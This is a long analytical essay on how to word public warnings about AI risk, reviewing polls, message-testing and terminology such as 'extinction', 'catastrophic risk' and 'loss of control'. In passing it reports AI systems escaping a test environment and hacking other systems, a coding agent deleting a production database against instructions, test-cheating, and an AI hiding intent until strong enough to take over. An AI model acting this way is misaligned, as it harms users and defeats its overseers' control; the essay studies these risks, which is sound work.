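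### How the words change after the poll

Readers usually learn about a poll from a summary, which often uses a different term. *Politico* asked whether AI "could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes those words but also describes the fear as one that AI will wipe out human society, which could happen with millions of survivors. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the same poll as being about "the extinction of humanity". Some people might also say that a dictatorship run by AI had destroyed humanity, so we can't tell how many of the 63 per cent had extinction in mind. *Politico* later asked about the same danger in six countries, and according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, more than half of adults in each saw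 at least a moderate risk. Respondents in France, Germany and Spain presumably answered a translated version of the question.

Specialists also change the wording when they report survey results. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post from a careers charity that has long worked on these risks, turns YouGov's "end of the human race on Earth" into "human extinction". The change is small, although humans could die out on Earth and survive elsewhere, such as on Mars. Kestin and Soares replace extinction with the broader term. Their summary says that 96 per cent of the audience wanted to make "AI existential risk" a global priority after the talk, but the sentence on the survey was about extinction.

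These changes suggest that many writers expect readers to treat the phrases as equivalent. They may be right, but the polls don't show whether they are, because no pollster asked respondents what they thought the words meant.

### What people find bad about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied what people have in mind when they judge human extinction. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and Oxford University students.

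In the first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. They rated how strongly they felt that people need to prevent it at an average of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. These results show strong support for a campaign against extinction, although a fifth of the sample did not call it bad.

The main studies tested whether people find extinction *uniquely* bad, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

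- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100 per cent.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, A to B or B to C. Going from A to B kills about four times as many people as going from B to C, but humanity could recover from B, while C would end its future. People should therefore choose the first difference if they care mainly about the deaths and the second if they care mainly about the lost future.

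Other groups read altered versions. For one group, the victims were zebras, and for another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth read that any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found the second difference greater, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

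| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, about four in five members of the public thought that most of the harm had been done by the time 80 per cent were dead. Oxford students were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, at 37 per cent. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the world's most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, so the people who write the warnings judge extinction very differently from most of their readers.

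Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and give little thought to the long term. This fits the earlier suspicion that nearly everyone condemns extinction mainly because it involves mass death. A leaflet that says "extinction" will probably make its readers think of billions of people dying, including themselves and their families, rather than of the thousands of generations who would never live.

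The study doesn't show whether the word "extinction" has any effect by itself. The basic version never uses the word and says only that a catastrophe kills everyone. The reminder about the long term says that humanity "goes extinct", but it also spells out that there would be no future for humanity. The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad was about twice as high with the reminder, and either or both of these changes could have caused the difference.

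The study doesn't favour "existential risk" either. That term is about the loss of humanity's future, which most participants overlooked until someone pointed it out. A few sentences of explanation made a large difference, and a campaigner could add them to a leaflet with either term in its headline. The researchers also didn't ask about a future in which everyone survives but AI rules permanently. People who judge a catastrophe by its deaths might find that future much less bad than philosophers do, or it might horrify them for other reasons.

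### The parallel with climate change

Researchers have compared terms for climate change in the kind of experiment that is missing for AI. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert et al., 2024) tested ten terms, including "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", on about 6,000 people in 63 countries. People who read the more dramatic terms were no more willing to act than people who read the other terms.

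Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found much the same in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (2024), an experiment with 5,137 Americans. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" made people no more concerned or willing to support climate policies than the more familiar "climate change" and "global warming". "Climate justice" did worst and was also the least familiar term. If "existential risk" is as unfamiliar to the public as its critics believe, this result counts against using it.

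An older experiment did find an effect. In 2011 Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz reported on a survey that asked some of its 2,267 American respondents whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44 per cent thought global warming was happening and 60 per cent thought climate change was. Among Democrats the figure was about 87 per cent for both. But the global warming question described the world's temperature as "going up" and the climate change question described it as "changing", so the two groups were judging slightly different claims. A Republican who thought the climate varied naturally in both directions could believe in climate change but not global warming.

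"Extinction risk" and "existential risk" differ in meaning at least as much as those two terms do, so the 2011 study may be the closer parallel. Most Americans had also heard about climate change for decades by 2024, so a new name was unlikely to change their minds. People who have only recently begun to think about superintelligence might be easier to influence. The climate experiments are a good reason to doubt that a more frightening term will by itself increase support, but they don't settle the question for AI.

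### The experiment that nobody has run

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning people to read one of two leaflets, identical except that one is headlined "AI poses an extinction risk to humanity" and the other "AI poses an existential risk to humanity". Half of each group would also read the same definition under the headline. If the people given the definition still judged the danger differently depending on the term, that would be a wording effect. If only the people without the definition differed, the two terms probably conveyed different outcomes.

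The researchers should first measure comprehension. They could ask people to describe in their own words what might happen, and then ask whether anyone would still be alive afterwards. The open question should come first, because seeing a list of answers would influence people's descriptions. Even professionals may not know their field's vocabulary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that only 21 per cent of 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

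The second measure should be urgency, because asking about concern would not be enough. In the poll Jain describes, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. The researchers could ask people to rank AI against other problems, as that poll did.

The third should be support for a policy that divides people, such as a pause in AI development, which 48 per cent favoured in the *Politico* poll. Independent safety standards for AI companies would be less suitable, because 86 per cent already favoured them in the Quinnipiac University Poll, which leaves little room for a better headline to raise support.

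The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 50 per cent of one group would support a pause and 55 per cent of the other. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

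*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the levels of support in the two groups. With support at 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives about 1,560 people per group. Slightly more exact versions give a few more, so 1,570 per group would be a sensible target. Testing both terms with and without the definition would take four groups, or about 6,280 people.

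Detecting a smaller effect would take far more people, about 9,800 per group for a rise from 50 to 52 per cent. Showing that the definition itself had narrowed the gap between the terms by 5 points would take about twice the original number in each group. The basic version is easily feasible, since the three experiments on stories about AI had 10,800 participants in total.

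## Does talk of human extinction persuade people or put them off?

Until someone runs that experiment, campaigners have to rely mostly on evidence about the subject of extinction rather than the label for it. Researchers have compared messages about existential risk with messages about other possible effects of AI, such as job losses. They have also surveyed an audience before and after it heard the case that AI could kill everyone. This evidence matters to the choice of term because "extinction risk" names the subject more plainly than "existential risk" does. If the subject drives readers away, the clearer term could lose people whom the vaguer one would have kept.

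The results seem to conflict. Americans who had to choose between short messages found the ones about existential risk least compelling, but an audience at Harvard was more worried on average after listening to an hour of argument about extinction.

### Eighteen messages about AI

The discouraging result comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation and two colleagues from other organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, so its staff share the worry and want to know how to spread it. The four surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: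 children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed a random four of the 18 messages, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. That comes to 60 showings per person, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A simple way to score a message is:

*score* = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

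Jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The paper prints the messages only in a figure, and its text doesn't quote the three on existential risk or specify whether they used the word "extinction". Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One line about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that without it the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the style, since messages about jobs and children did well whatever their framing.

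A forced ranking can't show whether a message puts people off. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all six would move people to act. The ranking could be the same whether a message about jobs would persuade 30 per cent of readers to sign a petition and one about existential risk 25 per cent, or the second figure were only 1 per cent. The survey also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it couldn't show whether reading about existential risk made anyone less willing to act.

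Other figures in the same paper suggest that people do worry about the subject when they don't have to rank it against other concerns. In a survey of five countries that Seismic ran in June 2025, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. The paper reports that about 60 per cent are concerned about losing control of AI, according to various polls, including Seismic's own. Campaigners still need the ranking, because a leaflet about AI competes with other demands on people's time.

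The scoring also gives everyone's choice the same weight. A message that most people find silly and a few find overwhelming will score badly, although those few might go on to run the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues mention in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, themselves included. They conclude that such people are unusual, and that spreading the same warning more widely won't be enough.

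### Why existential risk might have come last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations but states that it has no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling harder to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore get people's attention but also make them dismiss the warning. The survey's results fit this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, although people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. Those strangers' deaths are easier to think about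 than one's own, but a nuclear or biological weapon could kill the reader too.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace may find it hard to believe that it could soon threaten everyone. This mistake could well make people sceptical of detailed forecasts, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because it should also make them underestimate how soon AI will take their jobs.

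The third is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Most adults can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This fits the ranking best. The paper raises a difficult counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which it credits with changing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons even though no full nuclear war had happened. It responds that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But few American viewers had been in one of those cities, so pictures and stories must be able to partly substitute for experience.

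Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories can make a danger feel personal but don't reliably change people's opinions about policy. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system that knew something about their circumstances. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same topic, writing a personal one made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

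Support for policies on satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for those on science funding rose by only 0.16. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic, which is somewhat encouraging for a campaign about superintelligence. However, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 people, found that AI-written letters in the voice of someone from the future were no better than a factual report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate. Personalising the letters didn't help.

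Another, simpler explanation is that many people think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself reports. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and the chance of losing their job at one in two has an obvious reason to pick the message about jobs, even if they aren't avoiding the thought of death.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 support this explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

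Between the rounds, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The August script replaced the three executives with a plain account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

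The published summary gives no scores or numbers of participants, and the script changed in other ways too. For example, it now acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. So these groups can't show how much the incident alone contributed. But they suggest that some people reject warnings of extinction because they lack a reason to believe them, and that evidence can give them one.

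Both scripts began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. A leaflet could do the same. The survey of 18 messages compared the themes with each other, so it couldn't test what happens when one leads into another.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a much fuller case than a single sentence can make. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that it might be easier to give large language models good values because they learn from human writing.

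Before and after the event, people answered a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability, assuming that the companies building AI went largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched both sets of answers for 89 people. They treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, and the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

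Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that arguments would have more effect on people who hadn't heard them before. Experts may also have been better at spotting weaknesses in the case, or may have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive.

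The leaflet's readers would mostly be newcomers too, but this audience had chosen to come, and its average estimate before the talk was already about three times the researchers' 16 per cent. People who already think that AI may well end in disaster are likely to listen sympathetically.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and his co-author moderated the conversation. The survey was anonymous, which limits how far they could have influenced individual answers, but no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour of warnings. Another 40 people answered the first survey but had no matching answer to the second. If they were disproportionately people the talk hadn't convinced, the average rise is too high.

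The wide ranges also make the numbers rough. Someone who moved from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having moved 20 points, because the two answers fall in different ranges. The question included permanent disempowerment, so it isn't clear how much of the change concerned extinction. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

Even so, there was no sign that a talk about everyone dying put this audience off, and people were a little more confident in their estimates afterwards. A much shorter explanation may have some effect too. In a pilot study that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52 per cent of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after spending three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. A pilot study can't establish much, but three minutes is closer to the time someone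 might spend on a leaflet.

### The case for blunt speech

Soares and Yudkowsky think that people who expect extinction should say so, whatever polls suggest about jobs. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their book, Soares answers people who advise campaigners to talk instead about unemployment, terrorism or data centres' water use.

He mainly objects that softened messages look dishonest. Someone who privately thinks water use is a minor problem will probably argue about it badly, because they won't emphasise what would matter to someone who really cared. Listeners may conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Soares is harsher in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, where he calls timid communication useless at best, and harmful at worst "because it smells fishy".

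Soares also thinks it is unnecessary. He recalls dinners at which people who were "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out, perhaps within three years. Soares adds that there may be too little time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

The point about honesty is strong against a campaigner who expects everyone to die and talks only about water, but weaker against someone who worries about both jobs and extinction and starts with jobs. Soares's evidence that bluntness works is also thin. It comes mostly from private conversations, and an official who agrees to have dinner with him is probably more interested in superintelligence than most officials. He and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in "effective politicking".

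*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues, by contrast, that three years of prominent warnings, beginning soon after the launch of ChatGPT, failed to produce a mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But the lack of mass support may partly reflect that campaigners aimed their message mainly at universities and governments, so it hasn't been fairly tested on the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and describes the use of social videos to reach the public as a change of strategy.

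The deeper disagreement is about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. A law prompted by a teenager's suicide, for example, might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that politicians might instead pass only much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Soares replies that measures against deepfakes or terrorism do little to stop companies building superintelligence, and that the world is very unlikely to stumble on an adequate response without discussing the real problem.

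Whether campaigners need to talk about extinction may depend on the policy they want. In the Engagious focus groups, people supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and an emergency "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction. But none of them would ban superintelligence, and someone who has heard only that chatbots harm children has little reason to support a ban. A campaigner who wants a ban would have to explain the larger danger at some point, even if they start with a smaller one.

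### A warning with no explanation

People can find a blunt warning sincere and still not believe it. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without describing how AI would cause it. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, replied in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but couldn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. He planned to ask people who believed it could. In September 2026 a reporter for Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon's resignation post. She called it vague, "with no proof", and thought it was more likely to create anxiety than change because it didn't name a project that someone could shut down.

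Some critics considered how AI could cause human extinction and weren't convinced. Soon after the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. They thought AI was doing none of these, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't hunt anyone unless people give it weapons, and people decide how many data centres to build. They argued that an AI could do without humans only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, and that every step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

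This is a serious argument, and a one-sentence statement doesn't answer it. People who expect extinction can reply that they mean a later stage, when machines can maintain themselves. They can also question the checkpoints, since *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how each step could make the next one harder to resist. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI would manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend teaching the public about AI and developing tools against manipulation. The two sides disagree about whether those measures would work against a superintelligence.

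If a campaigner's leaflet gives a detailed scenario, such as an engineered plague, a reader may think of remote islands and decide that humanity would survive. Yet the danger would remain if AI had other methods. A common reply is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This works for someone who already accepts that AI might become an opponent, but sceptics often doubt that. Campaigners would probably do better to describe one possible scenario, make clear that it is an example, and explain why an AI might act against people.

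Famous supporters may not make a warning persuasive if it lacks an explanation. The 2023 statement relied heavily on its signatories, but warnings from two of them, Altman and Amodei, did little to convince conservatives in the July focus groups.

Unclear terms make the problem worse, because critics can't check whether a scenario leads to the predicted outcome unless they know what that outcome is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes vague claims and ambiguous terms in the debate, and proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction.

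### Is it alarmist?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Ng compared the warnings to earlier panics about technology, citing a collection of old newspaper stories in which lifts were said to cause brain fever and cars were called "the devil wagon". These comparisons are a reason for caution, but they can't show that a particular warning is false, since some alarming predictions about technology have been correct.

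Richards and colleagues object more carefully, comparing the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem, which leaves no room for debate.

They are right to reject infinite costs, but a warning about extinction doesn't need them. One can simply count the people alive today:

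*expected deaths* = *probability of extinction* × 8 billion

In a population of 8 billion, a 1 per cent probability of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million probability to 8,000. People who disagree about whether the subject deserves to be a global priority may therefore agree about how bad extinction would be and differ only over how likely it is. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the *Nature* editorial, is named for the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

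A warning can still sound alarmist to someone who hasn't done this calculation. Rethink Priorities points out that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, because people care strongly about those threats or find the comparison hard to believe. Its data didn't show whether this happened. It adds that the comparison stops readers from thinking the warning is about something smaller, such as lost jobs. A leaflet could use the word "extinction" without comparing AI to nuclear war.

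### Does it distract from present harms?

Critics also said that the 2023 statement drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Ng's letter quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who called warnings of doom a distraction from problems such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and mentions an article in *The Atlantic* that called such warnings a "decoy". As Richards and colleagues explain the argument, governments can pass only so many laws, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Making extinction a global priority would therefore leave less lawmaking, research and public attention for privacy, bias and jobs.

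Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in April 2025, reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

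Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

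The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses results that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
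|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
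| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Most of the ratings for immediate harms rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just missed the threshold. It would have been real evidence of distraction if it had recurred, but it didn't in the larger third experiment. Overall, this is good evidence against a large or consistent distraction effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

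Hoes doesn't appear to have wanted a result that would please campaigners. When she announced the study, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom" (quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). That was true in every group, including people who had just read about threats to humanity. In the third experiment, participants thought existential catastrophes were less likely than immediate harms and that AI was less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. This fits the suggestion that extinction came last among the 18 messages partly because people didn't expect it.

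The study also suggests that reminders of death do not make most people reject a warning. People who read about threats to humanity became more willing to believe that AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The change was modest, but they had read only five headlines with short introductions.

Ratings of this kind don't make people choose between concerns, so they don't test part of the critics' argument. Someone can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between them. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, not how governments spend their time, which problems researchers choose or what newspapers print over several years.

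Some policies may also force a choice between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models openly, which might help prevent a dangerous system from spreading but could make it harder to require transparency or prevent monopolies. Independent audits could serve both aims. If the leaflet supports audits, the campaigner can reasonably reply that audits help with present harms too, but a leaflet calling for limits on open models would need to explain why the limits were worth the drawbacks.

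## Would "catastrophic risk", "loss of control" or "takeover" do better?

A campaigner who finds "existential" too obscure and "extinction" too narrow or too alarming could avoid both words in a leaflet by borrowing one of several other terms that governments, companies and researchers already use for the danger from advanced AI. Each term has to pass the same four tests: a stranger should understand it, it should cover the outcomes the campaigner fears, it should convey how large the danger is, and officials should be willing to use it.

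### Catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" easily passes the last test, because California and New York have both written it into law. California's SB 53, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of three things:

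- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition and thresholds. It originally used the term "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this with California's term ahead of the law's start date of 1 January 2027. California had also lowered its own threshold, which was 100 people in an earlier draft,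 according to a California Assembly analysis.

Both laws set the bar far below extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, extinction would kill 160 million times as many as the threshold of 50. Even the death of a tenth of humanity, the threshold mentioned earlier for a global catastrophe, would kill 16 million times as many. The gap in money is smaller. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places extinction at the top of its scale of economic damage, at about $550 trillion. That is 550,000 times the legal figure, though any price on extinction is artificial.

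A low threshold makes sense in a law, since regulators want to hear about dangerous models long before one could kill everyone. But the definition leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Gradual disempowerment wouldn't qualify because it wouldn't arise from a single incident. A bloodless takeover might not qualify unless the AI took or destroyed enough property. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a tyranny might be exempt if it had changed the law first.

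Large AI companies have to use the term "catastrophic risk" because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about them. Its definition of the term doesn't mention extinction, so a company could presumably comply without mentioning it either.

People who follow AI safety have argued on an internet forum about whether to use the word "catastrophe" themselves. One preferred to talk about avoiding catastrophe because it sounded far more plausible and didn't require winning an argument about extinction, but admitted that listeners might underestimate the danger. Another thought the word hid what people meant, since a bank's loss of $500 million is also a catastrophe, and accused Anthropic of using it to avoid mentioning extinction or disempowerment. The example is a good one because, although that loss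 would fall short of California's threshold, an AI system that stole $1.1 billion by itself would meet it. The accusation is now partly out of date, because Anthropic's share filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks".

The first commenter also argued that an AI unable to cause a smaller catastrophe probably couldn't cause an existential one, so it makes sense to work on both together. But an AI with the goal of taking over might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, in which case a lack of smaller disasters would not be reassuring.

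A stranger will understand "catastrophic risk" but may imagine a plane crash or a flood. Adding "global" helps, although another commenter wasn't sure that "global catastrophic risk" would exclude something like COVID-19.

### Loss of control

"Loss of control" is more common in international reports and diplomacy. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control of AI as three global threats. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but in this speech he said neither "extinction" nor "existential". This wording suits a divided audience, since a government that doubts AI could kill everyone may still want people to stay in charge of it.

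The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led, counts a scenario as loss of control if nobody can control the AI any longer and regaining control would be impossible or "extremely costly". Some experts think this could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others think such outcomes are implausible.

Other official definitions are looser. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses "loss of control" whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. The panel was assessing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and found that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Under the panel's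 definition, those agents were arguably out of control until someone stopped them. Under the Safety Report's, the incident would count only if regaining control had been extremely costly. The definitions differ even though Bengio, who leads the Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel.

The European Union's code of practice for AI models describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this description could cover an AI that cheats on a test, or the coding system that deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy specialist who called the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control. If people use the same words for such incidents and for the end of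 human rule, the public may stop listening, a danger Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf".

Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works for scenarios that would count as loss of control under at least one of four official definitions. They found 40, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, a war and attacks on infrastructure. They left out human disempowerment because they thought it too uncertain, even though a permanent loss of control is close to what "disempowerment" means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes it, warning that an irreversible loss of control could lead to a lasting dystopia or the "complete marginalization of humanity" without extinction.

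"Loss of control" does well on the first test, because everyone knows what it means. It may also be persuasive, since AI researchers gave higher estimates when a question mentioned it, and polls suggest that most people worry about it. But most of the things people lose control of are small. Stix and colleagues found that in other industries the phrase can describe a car that swerves from its driver's intended path or an aircraft that leaves its flight path. Drivers and pilots often recover from these incidents. "Permanent loss of control" would convey the scale better and is still short.

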